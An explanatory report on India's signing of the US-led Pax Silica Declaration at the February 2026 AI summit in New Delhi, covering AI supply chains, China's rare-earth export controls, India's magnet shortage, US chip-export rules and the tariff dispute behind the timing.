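# India's signing of the Pax Silica Declaration at the February 2026 AI summit

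## The AI supply chain and US–India technology ties before Pax Silica

On 20 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want to secure the AI supply chain. India signed the group's founding text, the Pax Silica Declaration, and a bilateral addendum with the United States on AI regulation, investment and access to computing power. According to The Wire, the signatories were US ambassador Sergio Gor, Jacob Helberg of the US State Department, and S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's electronics and IT ministry.

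A magnet shortage made supply chains an urgent issue in India before chips did. In the spring of 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals, and within weeks Indian scooter and car makers were running short of parts. Following a chip through production helps explain why an agreement about AI covers this kind of shortage.

### From ore to data centre

*Pax Silica*, a 2026 paper by Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts for the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, splits the hardware side of the AI supply chain into twelve steps. For each step, it names who leads and which Pax Silica members contribute most. India appears at four: mining, chip design, the simpler kind of chip packaging, and final assembly of electronics. The paper gives no quantities for India, so the list doesn't show how much India contributes at each step.

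An AI chip is mostly silicon, which refiners extract from quartz. Chip factories and data centres also depend on many critical minerals, which industry needs but few countries mine or refine. Rare earths, which comprise the 15 lanthanides plus scandium and yttrium, matter mainly for their use in magnets. A magnet of neodymium, iron and boron is far stronger for its size than an ordinary ferrite magnet, so engineers choose it when a small motor has to be powerful or precise. Electric cars, missiles, chipmaking machines, disk drives and cooling fans all contain such motors.

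China mines most of the world's rare earths. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI, cites US Geological Survey estimates that China mined 270,000 of the about 390,000 tonnes produced worldwide in 2025. India mined 2,900 tonnes in 2024, according to Geological Survey figures quoted by the exam-preparation company Unacademy.

China's lead comes close to a monopoly at the refining stage. Rare earths occur together in the same ore, so refineries have to separate them, which can take hundreds of chemical stages, and then turn each one into high-purity metal. Magnet makers alloy the metal with iron and boron, grind the alloy to powder, press it and sinter it (heat it until it fuses). Sanderson puts China's share at about 91% of separation and metal production and about 94% of sintered magnets. Byrappa and colleagues put China's share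 of refining for the battery metals lithium and cobalt at roughly 55–65%.

American companies lead in planning chip architecture and in electronic design automation, the software that turns the plan into masks, the stencils through which a factory prints the circuit. Design is also where India had most to offer in 2025. Greater Kashmir reported a claim at the signing ceremony that Indian engineers were designing two-nanometre chips, which are among the most advanced. Many such engineers work in the Indian offices of foreign chip companies, which own the designs.

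Fabrication means printing the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, layer by layer. The most advanced machines for this come from the Netherlands, while Japan and the United States supply much of the other equipment. The light-sensitive chemicals come largely from Japan and South Korea. Taiwan's TSMC held 69.9% of the world market for contract chipmaking in 2025, according to a figure cited by Byrappa and colleagues. South Korea leads in memory chips, which AI training uses in bulk, and China leads in older, simpler chips made in large volumes. India is missing from all of these steps, and no factory in the country could make an advanced AI processor in 2025.

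Packaging turns the printed wafer into something a computer can use. Advanced packaging, which AI processors need, joins several chips into one high-performance unit. Taiwan dominates this work. Basic packaging consists of testing chips for defects and sealing them in protective cases. China leads in basic packaging, and India is among the other contributors, as it is in the assembly of finished electronics.

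The chip goes into a server, which is housed in a data centre, a building that supplies thousands of servers with power, cooling and network connections. The industry calls their processing power compute. American companies owned the largest share of AI compute in 2025, followed by Chinese companies. India had a huge number of AI users and a growing data-centre industry, but it had to import the processors.

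India could mine ore, help design chips and assemble finished machines, but other countries controlled nearly every step in between. The gap in refining was the first to cause problems.

### The rare-earth shortage of 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China's commerce ministry began to require export licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with their compounds and alloys. It left out neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in most permanent magnets, but magnets containing dysprosium or terbium still needed a licence. Manufacturers add small amounts of these two metals so that magnets keep their strength when hot, as they must inside an electric car's motor.

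Tariffs explain the timing of China's export controls better than the policy itself. Sanderson points out that Beijing had already built the legal framework, with an export-control law in 2020 and rules on dual-use goods in 2024. Sanderson adds that the controls may also have been meant to keep scarce metal at home, because China imports heavy rare earths from Myanmar, where fighting had cut March 2025 shipments by 89% from a year earlier. The purpose that turned out to matter for India was one that analysts at S&P Global thought likely, which was to use licences to refuse buyers in any country that China suspected of passing material on to the United States. Gallium and germanium had reached American buyers this way, through South Korea and Japan, after China restricted them in 2023.

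China's magnet exports collapsed at once. Worldwide shipments fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, according to a Reuters report on GDN Online. That was half the April figure, 74% below the year before and the lowest in more than five years. Customs practice made the drop worse because a single code covers magnets of every chemistry, and officials grew wary of all of them. Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026) presents the five-year low as a figure for exports to India, but the number matches the worldwide total.

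Indian manufacturers felt the shortage within two months. Most electric vehicles use rare-earth magnets in their motors, and petrol cars use smaller amounts in parts such as electric power steering, according to bne IntelliNews' *China’s curb on rare earth magnet exports could significantly impact Indian EV*. In June, Walia reported in India's Financial Express that the industry had two to three weeks of supply left and that executives were preparing to fly to China. The scooter maker Bajaj Auto warned that its July production was at risk, according to Fortune (2025). Suzuki, the Japanese parent of India's largest carmaker, had already stopped making some models. Outlook Business' *Why China’s New Rare Earth Policy Has Cast a “Dark Cloud”* reported that the head of TVS Motor, another two-wheeler company, said production could halt and prices could rise, and that Bajaj's management said about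 30 Indian licence applications were stuck in China.

Business Standard calls the impact of the rare earth magnet export restrictions on India severe, but the official account is milder. On 25 July the commerce ministry told Parliament that the restrictions had caused bottlenecks for car and electronics makers, but that companies in the big industrial clusters of Maharashtra had sent it no specific reports of higher costs or delayed projects, according to The Week's *Export restrictions on rare earth magnets impacting supply chain bottlenecks* (2025). Later in the year, company executives said that sales in the autumn festival season would have been higher without the shortage, according to Segmenty's *China grants license to Indian companies to import rare earth magnets*. Television makers, who use the magnets in loudspeakers, had enough stock for the season and looked for substitutes. All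 this suggests that the restrictions reduced output and sales but did not cause a general standstill, which the ministry would surely have mentioned in its answer.

On 19 August, after talks with India's foreign minister S. Jaishankar, China announced that it would ease restrictions on rare earths, fertilisers and tunnelling machines for India, according to Al Jazeera's *How rare earth shortages are stalling India’s burgeoning EV sector*. Light rare-earth magnets then began to arrive again, but in mid-October Indian firms were still waiting for approvals for magnets containing heavy rare earths, although European and South-East Asian buyers had already received theirs.

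The delay arose from China's conditions on exporting heavy rare earth magnets to India. Every buyer had to file an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who would use the magnets and for what. Northeast Herald's *China seeks India’s assurance against re-export of heavy rare earth magnets*, following a report in The Economic Times, said China also wanted New Delhi to guarantee that the magnets would stay in India and not be re-exported to the United States. China also asked for safeguards like those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods to which India belongs and China does not.

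On 30 October India's foreign ministry confirmed that some companies had their licences, but its spokesperson named no firms or conditions, according to Devdiscourse's *India says companies have licences to import rare earth magnets from China*. Mohan (2025), in *MEA*, cited unnamed sources in identifying the companies as Continental India, DE Diamond, Hitachi and Jay Ushin, and reported that they had promised in their certificates that no material would go to the United States or into defence production. Nearly 30 further applications were still pending, according to Outlook Business' *Hitachi and 3 Other Firms Get Nod for Rare Earth Imports*. The evidence for the restriction on supplying the United States thus comes from anonymous officials and company sources, though several newspapers reported it independently. A week later a government source told Dey (2025), in *Rare earth export*,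 that China had made this restriction one of its conditions, and that Indian importers now needed to find out whether it still applied.

On 9 October 2025, China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, adding five elements and dozens of refining technologies. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence even to ship goods between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the goods' value. CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* describes case-by-case review of rare-earth inputs for advanced computing, which would have brought the dispute directly into the AI supply chain. On 30 October, Trump and President Xi Jinping met at Busan in South Korea and agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and in exchange the United States suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions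 to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms.

The suspension agreed at Busan covered only the October measures and left the April licensing rules in force, according to China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* Some Indian accounts nonetheless treat Busan as the end of the episode. The White House spoke of general licences for the April list, but China did not confirm them at the time. Sanderson expects the April controls to outlast any trade deal. The suspension itself is temporary, and on 9 November 2026 China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

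In October 2025, while Indian companies were promising to keep Chinese magnets away from American customers, China's own magnet shipments to the United States reached a nine-month high, according to customs data in The Financial Express' *China Oct rare earth magnet exports fall for a second month* (2025).

### India's import dependence and its unused reserves

Estimates of how many magnets India buys differ by a factor of a hundred because they cover different products. The official table in the Ministry of Heavy Industries' *Disruption in the Supply of Rare Earth Magnets* (2025) uses customs categories that include many kinds of magnets, while private estimates are meant to cover only rare-earth magnets.

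| What the count covers | Period | Tonnes imported | Share from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All permanent magnets (Walia) | Year to March 2025 | 53,700 | 93% |
| Permanent magnets of metal (Ministry of Heavy Industries) | Year to March 2025 | 19,573 | 90% |
| Rare-earth magnets and magnet alloys, from China only (Segmenty) | 2024 | about 2,850 | – |
| Rare-earth magnets (Outlook Business) | Year to March 2025 | 870 | – |
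| Rare-earth magnets, estimate by the rating agency Crisil (bne IntelliNews) | Year to March 2025 | about 540 | over 80% |

The 870 tonnes cost ₹306 crore (a crore is ten million), or about ₹3,500 a kilogram, while the 53,700 tonnes cost ₹1,744 crore, or about ₹325 a kilogram. At that price, most of the larger quantity must have been cheap magnets with little or no rare earth in them, so the smaller figure in the table is closer to the scale of the rare-earth problem.

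A widely quoted measure of the shortage uses the broad count. Kartik (2025), in *Magnet imports slide as auto cos eye shift away from China*, reported that India's imports of permanent magnets fell 56% in April–September 2025, to 16,281 tonnes. But the year before had been abnormal, with import volumes up 88% and their value up only 5%. The half-year total was more than half of the roughly 28,700 tonnes India imported in the whole year to March 2024. The shortage was in a few hundred tonnes of special magnets that car makers could not replace quickly.

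India depended heavily on China for magnets and rare earths. According to the Ministry of Heavy Industries, China's share of India's metal magnets rose from 82% to 90% by weight in two years. Its share by value was lower, at 81%, because Chinese magnets were cheaper than others. The Ministry of Mines' *Import of Rare Earth Metals* (2025) lists 2,270 tonnes of rare-earth metals and compounds for the year to March 2024, of which about 65% came directly from China. Jeffrey Bean of the Observer Research Foundation gave a higher estimate, telling Business Standard that China's share of India's rare-earth imports was probably "well above 90 per cent". Some counts support that figure for magnets, but the Ministry of Mines data do not support it for metals and compounds.

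The US Geological Survey ranks India's rare-earth reserves third in the world, after those of China and Brazil. In July 2025 the Indian government put the country's resources at 7.23 million tonnes of rare-earth oxide in monazite, a heavy mineral in beach and river sands, and 1.29 million tonnes in the hard rocks of Gujarat and Rajasthan, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Parliament Question* (2025). India had imported no rare-earth ore in ten years, but its factories were short of finished magnets, which take several industrial steps to make from ore.

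In its explanation to Parliament, the government cited low-grade deposits, regulatory constraints and a limited processing industry, according to IANS's *India has over 8.5 million tonnes rare earth reserves*. The regulatory constraints exist largely because monazite contains about 10% thorium oxide. Thorium oxide is radioactive, so the atomic-energy authorities help decide who may handle the mineral.

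Geology is another limit, often overlooked in discussions of India's reserves. According to Sanderson, the rare-earth content of an average monazite ore is 16% neodymium, 0.6% dysprosium and 0.05% terbium. A larger Indian refining industry would therefore produce plenty of neodymium, which China's April controls did not cover, but very little dysprosium or terbium, the two metals Indian car makers lacked.

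India refined some rare earths. IREL, a state-owned company with exclusive mining rights, runs extraction plants in Odisha and refineries in Kerala, and planned to produce 450 tonnes of neodymium in the year to March 2026, according to DIGITIMES. But India lacked an industry to turn the output into magnets. IREL had been selling material to an Indian subsidiary of the Japanese trading house Toyota Tsusho, which processed it and shipped it to magnet makers in Japan. An agreement between the Indian and Japanese governments made it awkward for IREL to stop these sales.

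Private investors had good reasons to stay away. Chinese magnet makers get back the 13% value-added tax on their raw materials when they export, but foreign competitors buying the same materials do not. Beijing can also push world prices down by raising its production quotas, as happened in 2023 and 2024, and it has restricted exports of processing technology since at least 2002. The Indian government was slow to invest as well. In the two years to March 2025, the mines ministry approved 11 rare-earth research projects worth a total of ₹9.33 crore, a little over $1 million. The cabinet approved a much larger National Critical Mineral Mission in January 2025, with planned spending of ₹16,300 crore over seven years, but that was barely two months before the Chinese controls.

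### iCET, TRUST and the withdrawn chip-export tiers

India had been discussing these weaknesses with the United States for three years. In May 2022, President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which covered AI, quantum computing, semiconductors and wireless networks. Their national security advisers chaired its first meeting in Washington on 31 January 2023. The two governments put the advisers in charge because sharing advanced technology raises questions of export controls and military secrecy that trade ministries cannot settle by themselves.

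Its results were uneven. The joint research grants for AI and quantum technology that the two governments announced in 2024 totalled just over $2 million. A more substantial plan followed in September 2024, to build a chip plant in India with support from the US Space Force. The plant would make infrared, gallium nitride and silicon carbide chips for sensors, communications and power electronics. These chips are important to armed forces, but they are not the processors used to train AI models.

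iCET also covered critical minerals. In July 2025 the Indian government told Parliament that iCET was one of the forums it was using to strengthen mineral supply, along with the Minerals Security Partnership, an older US-led group that India had joined in 2023. But when the magnets ran short, neither arrangement had an alternative supplier ready, and Indian diplomats had to negotiate with Beijing. This precedent is relevant to judging what Pax Silica membership might be worth to India.

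Trump and Modi replaced iCET with TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology") when they met in Washington on 13 February 2025. TRUST kept most of iCET's subject matter but put more emphasis on business. The leaders promised a joint plan by the end of the year for building large AI data centres in India with American technology, including how to finance, power and connect them. They also launched a scheme to recover lithium, cobalt and rare earths from the waste of aluminium, coal and oil companies. The State Department later presented India's entry into Pax Silica as a step towards the goals of TRUST, in the announcement reproduced in Punjab Outlook's *United States and India Sign Pax Silica Declaration*.

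American data centres in India need American chips, and when TRUST began, it was unclear how many India could buy. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration had published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain, could buy them almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. India was in the large middle tier, along with Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

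A country in that tier was limited to compute equal to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though its government could double the limit by agreeing security terms with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit, and a company that passed a security review could obtain up to 320,000 chips over two years under a separate allowance. American cloud companies could also build in India, but a company with the broadest form of approval could place no more than 7% of its AI computing capacity in any one country outside the top tier.

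These allowances would have covered most Indian demand at the time, but they were too restrictive for the very large clusters that the leading AI companies were starting to build, some with 100,000 chips or more. The rules also ranked India below some other American partners. Despite two years of iCET and membership of the Quad alongside the United States, Japan and Australia, India still needed American permission for purchases that Norway or New Zealand could make freely.

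The ceilings never took effect, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The withdrawal removed the ceilings but did not assure India's supply, since Washington could still write a new rule.

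American policy then moved from restricting chip exports towards promoting them. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up exports of what Washington calls the American AI stack, from chips and servers to models and applications. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) argues that Washington saw India as indispensable to that effort because of its engineers, data and enormous market. In August, however, the administration doubled its tariffs on Indian goods to 50%.

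## The launch without India in December 2025 and the invitation that followed

The 50% tariffs were still in force when the US State Department launched Pax Silica without India at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. India joined ten weeks later. In between, the two governments had agreed the outline of a trade deal, and the timing alone might suggest that the deal got India in.

### The Washington summit

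The meeting began with the signing of the Pax Silica Declaration. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) lists seven signatories: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Japan and the United States had signed a bilateral statement before the meeting, and *US views India as "Highly Strategic Partner"* (Bhardwaj, 2025) traces the idea for the group to talks between the two governments.

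The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) took part in the launch without signing the declaration. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) attended as guests. Press reports often confused these groups. For example, Goel (2025), in *India in talks with US to join Pax Silica*, counted the Netherlands and the UAE among the signatories, although the UAE signed only in January and the Netherlands had not signed by the end of that month.

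Jacob Helberg, who chaired the summit, had been under secretary of state for economic affairs for less than two months. He had previously worked at Google, advised the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, and sat on a commission that advises Congress on China. He also founded the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with members of Congress, and wrote a 2021 book, *The Wires of War*, on the contest with China over technology. In 2024 he campaigned for the law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned and gave $2 million to Trump's election campaign.

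Helberg explained his plans on 29 January 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Members would first agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure so that, for example, no partner would sell its biggest port to a foreign military. They would act together against dumping, which means selling goods so cheaply that competitors elsewhere go out of business. They would also discuss raising production, capping their dependence on risky supplies and lowering the caps over time, and giving one another preferential access to their markets, starting with minerals.

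Factories, refineries and transport links were to follow, beginning with pilot projects between two or a few countries. Helberg wanted private companies to run these projects and governments to remove regulatory obstacles. He said the group had roughly 76% of the world's chipmaking capacity, a figure that presumably includes Taiwan, which had attended the summit but not signed.

Helberg told the Hudson audience that Pax Silica was "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". But he also said China's export controls had shown companies how fragile their supply chains were, and he almost certainly meant China when he complained about an unnamed country with a long record of dumping. American policy towards China was not uniformly hostile at the time. Days after the summit, Helberg defended Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell some of its AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to Kyiv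 Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. Later in December, the administration postponed tariffs on Chinese semiconductors until June 2027.

### How Washington chose the first members

Journalists asked about India at a State Department briefing on 17 December. Telangana Today's *India a ‘highly strategic potential partner’ in supply chain security efforts* (2025) gives the fullest account of Helberg's answer. He said the United States had started with semiconductor manufacturing, whose "nucleus" was Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands. It wanted to begin with a small discussion and then turn to countries further down the supply chain. The plan for 2026 included a way for countries to join if they were aligned, reliable and able to contribute something distinctive.

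Helberg denied that India's absence had anything to do with the tariff dispute, saying that trade and supply-chain talks were on separate tracks. He called India a "highly strategic potential partner" and said he was in almost daily contact with officials in New Delhi. He also announced that he would attend the AI summit there in February, where he hoped the two sides could agree on some concrete milestones.

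IANS's *US says India remains 'key partner' despite not joining Pax Silica* reports that Helberg, at the same briefing, distinguished Pax Silica from the older Minerals Security Partnership. The partnership was mainly a group of buyers, while Pax Silica was supposed to be a group of suppliers, through which governments could talk to the companies that make and operate the supply chain. By that standard India had a weak claim to a founding place, because it bought its AI processors and most of its magnets abroad.

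The emphasis on manufacturing therefore explains India's absence reasonably well, but it doesn't explain which other countries took part or signed. Australia signed on the first day, although its main contribution is minerals, one of the areas that Helberg said would come later. The UAE, which took part in the summit, offers energy and investment money rather than chip factories. Two of the five countries in Helberg's nucleus, Taiwan and the Netherlands, did not sign. Kyiv Post reported that Washington also assessed candidates on their alignment with American geopolitical priorities. That test allowed officials to take political disputes into account, whether or not they did so with India.

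India and the United States had several disputes at the time. Trump's 50% tariff on Indian goods combined a 25% "reciprocal" tariff, his name for the rates he set country by country in 2025, with a 25% penalty for buying Russian crude oil. India had bought much more of it since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the Indian government defended the purchases as a way to control inflation. According to The Wire, the combined rate, in force since August, was the highest the United States imposed on any country.

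India and the United States also disagreed about how the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 ended. Trump repeatedly said that he had prevented a nuclear war by threatening both countries with tariffs of 200–250%. India said that Pakistan had asked for a ceasefire and that the two armies had arranged it without a mediator. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that India's absence from Pax Silica surprised some observers because Washington and New Delhi had an ambitious technology agenda despite the trade dispute. The other three members of the Quad had signed.

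Another explanation is that India had too little to offer. In *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026), Bhandari, a researcher at the think tank Carnegie India, reviews the hardware in the American AI stack: chips, servers, accelerators, storage, cloud services and networking. India has only a modest position in nearly all of it. Indian companies rank among the ten largest suppliers of some data-centre equipment, such as backup power systems and switchgear, but the AI processors in Indian data centres come from Nvidia and Google. This supports Helberg's account of the selection, although Bhandari was writing about what India must do to benefit from membership, not why it missed the first meeting.

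India had also joined an earlier American-led group late. The United States launched the Minerals Security Partnership in 2022 without India, which joined in June 2023. The Biden administration was seeking closer ties with India at the time and had started iCET with it, so joining late does not prove there was a quarrel. Bhardwaj reported in December that observers thought India could join Pax Silica later in the same way.

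Helberg's denial is still hard to accept in full. At the Hudson Institute, a journalist asked whether Trump's erratic foreign policy was making it harder to recruit allies. Helberg replied that it had made the whole effort possible, and called the tariffs "probably our biggest source of leverage". He also said talks with Pax Silica partners about preferential market access had grown out of the renegotiation of trade terms. He did not apply these general remarks to India. But if tariffs were helping to bring other countries in, trade and supply-chain policy were less separate than he had told reporters six weeks earlier.

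The evidence best supports a mixed explanation. India's small role in chipmaking was reason enough for Washington to leave it for later. Washington evidently made exceptions for some other countries without large chip industries, but poor relations with India gave it little reason to make another.

### The reaction in India

Indian critics mostly blamed the quarrel for India's omission. On 13 December Jairam Ramesh, a senior leader of the opposition Congress party, wrote on X that India would "undoubtedly" have benefited from belonging to the group, according to Rediff. He was not surprised that India had been left out, given what he called the sharp downturn in relations between Trump and Modi since 10 May, the day of the ceasefire with Pakistan. He also noted that the news came a day after Modi posted enthusiastically about a phone call with Trump. Ramesh read the name Pax Silica, Latin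 for a peace of silicon, as a response to "Pax Sinica", a Chinese-led order.

Katju wrote in *India’s Exclusion From Trump’s Pax Silica Is a Bad Omen* that a new game had begun and that India would have to watch from the sidelines for now. An Asia Times commentary called the decision to leave India out "a snub of the first order".

Goel noted on 26 December that India had issued no official statement on Pax Silica, even though Helberg was by then talking openly about Indian membership. Ramesh renewed his criticism in early January, after Washington threatened to raise its tariffs again over Russian oil. He argued that Modi's personal diplomacy had brought India no concrete benefits, according to Asia News Network's *Indian Congress slams PM Modi’s personal diplomacy as US signals higher tariffs* (2026).

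On 13 January, a day after the United States announced that it would invite India, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the electronics and IT ministry, said the invitation showed that the world recognised India as a trusted partner in critical technology supply chains. He added that his minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was in Washington for a meeting on critical minerals, and that India was at the "high table" on such matters, according to NDTV's *India Pax Silica Inclusion Reflects Strategic Trust*. He was responding to the charge that India lacked influence, but he did not explain its absence from the December launch.

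Critics probably exaggerated what India had lost. Bhandari records a concern that India had missed an opportunity to shape semiconductor supply chains with like-minded countries, but the group had hardly begun that work by January. The declaration is not binding, and Helberg said in late January that the group had yet to create its working groups and that it was too early to announce its projects.

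### From Gor's invitation to the trade framework

According to Goel's report of 26 December, Helberg told Bloomberg that India could join in the first half of 2026. This was the first public sign of a change, and it came only nine days after he had promised a path for new members.

In his arrival speech at the embassy in New Delhi on 12 January 2026, the new US ambassador, Sergio Gor, promised that the United States would invite India to join Pax Silica "as a full member next month". News India Times' *President Trump sends “warm wishes” to people of India* (2026) reproduces the speech in full. The Wire called the invitation the speech's only concrete policy announcement. Gor said the two countries were still negotiating on trade and would hold their next call the following day, but that India's size made a deal difficult to finish. He attached no trade condition to the invitation.

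On the day Gor spoke, Helberg was in Qatar to sign it up as the group's eighth member. Middle East Eye's *Qatar joins US 'Pax Silica' as it races to catch up* (2026) reported that the State Department called Qatar an indispensable partner because of its investments in energy, advanced technology and minerals. Qatar has only about three million people and is outside Helberg's nucleus of chipmakers, but it has plenty of gas and a state investment fund worth $524 billion. The UAE signed two days later, on 14 January, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) reported that Helberg now described the group as a "coalition of capabilities", with membership based on each country's industrial strengths and companies.

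The Gulf accessions help explain India's invitation. Qatar and the UAE both joined within weeks of the December summit without a chip industry, and Qatar, unlike the UAE, had not taken part in the summit. By mid-January, Washington was clearly admitting countries for other contributions. Helberg was also relaxed about partners with ties to China. He said at the Hudson Institute that a purity test would leave the United States short of friends, and that minerals were much less sensitive than chip manufacturing. He instead promised strict safeguards for the most advanced technology. India bought Russian oil and Chinese electronics but had engineers, minerals and a huge market, so it could fit these terms more easily than those of December.

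On 3 February 2026, before India had joined Pax Silica, its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, met Secretary of State Marco Rubio in Washington to discuss a formal arrangement for cooperation on exploring for, mining and processing critical minerals, according to Patel (2026), in *Jaishankar Meets Rubio Ahead of Critical Minerals Ministerial*. The next day Rubio hosted the first Critical Minerals Ministerial, to which Helberg had also invited the UAE.

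Jaishankar told the meeting that production of these minerals was too concentrated and that countries should reduce the risk through structured cooperation. The rare-earth shortage of 2025 had given India its own reasons to make this argument. He cited India's minerals mission and its planned "rare earth corridors", and declared support for FORGE, a new American-backed minerals forum, according to News On AIR's *EAM Jaishankar Highlights Need for Global Cooperation on Critical Minerals* (2026). India was thus taking part in one American supply-chain initiative more than two weeks before it signed the declaration of another, Pax Silica.

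The trade talks produced a deal in the same week. Trump announced the agreement with India on 2 February, and a framework followed on 7 February. According to Fortune (2026), it would lower the reciprocal tariff from 25% to 18% and remove the Russian oil penalty. An American importer who had owed $50 in these tariffs on $100 of Indian goods would owe $18.

| Part of the US tariff on Indian goods | From August 2025 | Under the February 2026 framework |
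|---|---|---|
| "Reciprocal" tariff | 25% | 18% |
| Penalty for buying Russian oil | 25% | removed |
| Total | 50% | 18% |

Most of the relief, 25 of the 32 percentage points, therefore came from settling the dispute about oil. Trump said that Modi had agreed to stop buying Russian crude and to buy from the United States, and perhaps Venezuela, instead. According to The Wire, when reporters asked Gor about the purchases on 20 February, he said that the United States had seen India diversify its supply and that "there is a commitment". Both accounts of the promise are American, and Gor's is vaguer than Trump's.

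Under the framework, the two countries will also establish rules of origin, which determine how much of a product must come from a country for it to qualify for the lower tariff. Bhandari points out that comparable American deals only give the parties a right to set such rules, and considers the Indian text arguably the strictest. Because Indian electronics contain many Chinese parts, strict rules would push manufacturers to buy components elsewhere, which is also an aim of Pax Silica. Bhandari expects the rules to strengthen India's reputation as a trustworthy partner.

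### Whether the trade thaw opened the door

By the time India signed, officials and reporters were linking Pax Silica to trade. Gor cited the trade deal, Pax Silica and defence cooperation together as proof of what the two countries could do. Fortune saw India's entry "combined with trade concessions" as a strategic convergence. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the signing as another indication that the two sides were resetting relations after a turbulent year.

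The invitation came before the trade deal, so the completed deal cannot have produced it. Gor announced the invitation three weeks before Trump announced the deal and 26 days before the framework. At the time, Indian goods still faced the full 50% tariff, which Washington had been threatening to raise only a week earlier. The trade negotiations were still unfinished on 28 January, when unnamed sources told Business Standard (2026) that the talks were going well. Helberg nonetheless said the next day that he looked forward to welcoming India in February.

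A weaker version of this claim is more plausible. By January, both governments may have expected a trade deal and arranged the invitation as part of a general repair of relations. Gor, a close associate of Trump who had talked to him the day before, discussed both the trade talks and the invitation in one speech. Setting the invitation for the following month left time for the talks to succeed. If they had collapsed, either side could have postponed the signing.

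The State Department's known plans can explain the timing without the trade talks. By 17 December Helberg had decided to widen the group in 2026 and to travel to New Delhi in February. By 26 December he was discussing Indian entry within six months. The AI summit was an obvious occasion because the American delegation was already in the city. Bhandari thinks the summit's subject also suited the signing, because he reads Pax Silica as always having been more about AI than about semiconductors, despite how the Indian press interpreted it.

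Bhandari also suggests a commercial motive. He sees Pax Silica as the front end of Washington's campaign to spread American AI technology and keep Chinese systems out, and calls its offer of access to trusted partners a reversal of the Biden-era rule that had placed India in the second tier. Helberg's comments at the Hudson Institute fit this view. He said that the United States had to win market share as well as the race to innovate, and that he wanted "everyone on the American stack". India has so many AI users that it was too large a market to leave out for long, whether the tariff was 50% or 18%.

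The framework probably mattered more to India's decision to sign than to the US decision to invite it. In January the opposition was accusing Modi of getting nothing from his friendship with Trump. Joining a US-led group while Indian exporters paid the highest US tariff rate of any country would have made that accusation much more damaging. Once the rate was due to fall to 18%, Modi's government could sign without that embarrassment.

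## The signing on 20 February 2026 and what the declaration says

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on the morning of 20 February, the fifth day of the summit. Krishnan, Gor and Helberg signed both the declaration and the February statement, a separate US–India text on AI policy. The witnesses were Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics and IT minister, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026). India's foreign ministry announced both texts in a single social media post, which made them easy to confuse.

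### The speeches and the panel discussion

Before the signing, Gor presented Pax Silica as the next step after the interim trade agreement, which he said had removed friction that had held the two countries back for too long. According to Asianet Newsable, he said the group would secure the whole chain, from mines through chip factories to the data centres that run the most advanced AI. He called India's entry strategic and essential, and pointed to the country's deep talent. IANS's *India joining 'Pax Silica' will shape 21st century order* (2026) adds that he praised India's progress in processing critical minerals and said Washington was prepared to share trusted technologies with India.

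Gor also welcomed India as a co-founder of the coalition, though seven countries had founded it in December and two more had joined before India. The flattery suited India's government, whose opponents had criticised it for missing the launch.

Helberg's speech was mostly about building industry. He said the partners were securing everything from minerals in the ground to silicon wafers and AI, and that free people should build the future together rather than wait for someone to give it to them, according to The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. He also credited Gor with bringing the two capitals closer. The lines newspapers quoted most, about blackmail and weaponised dependency, go well beyond the text of the declaration.

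Helberg then chaired a discussion with Gor, Krishnan and the heads of two chip companies. Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports Powering the Future India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarises the session. Washington's commercial interest was more obvious in the session's title than anywhere in the declaration. Gor named AI as a priority for his three years as ambassador.

Sanjay Mehrotra, chief executive of the American memory-chip maker Micron, described the $2.75 billion plant his company was about to open at Sanand in Gujarat as the pioneering project of semiconductor manufacturing in India, according to Asianet Newsable. The plant assembles and tests chips but does not fabricate them. India already had a small role in this packaging stage of the supply chain.

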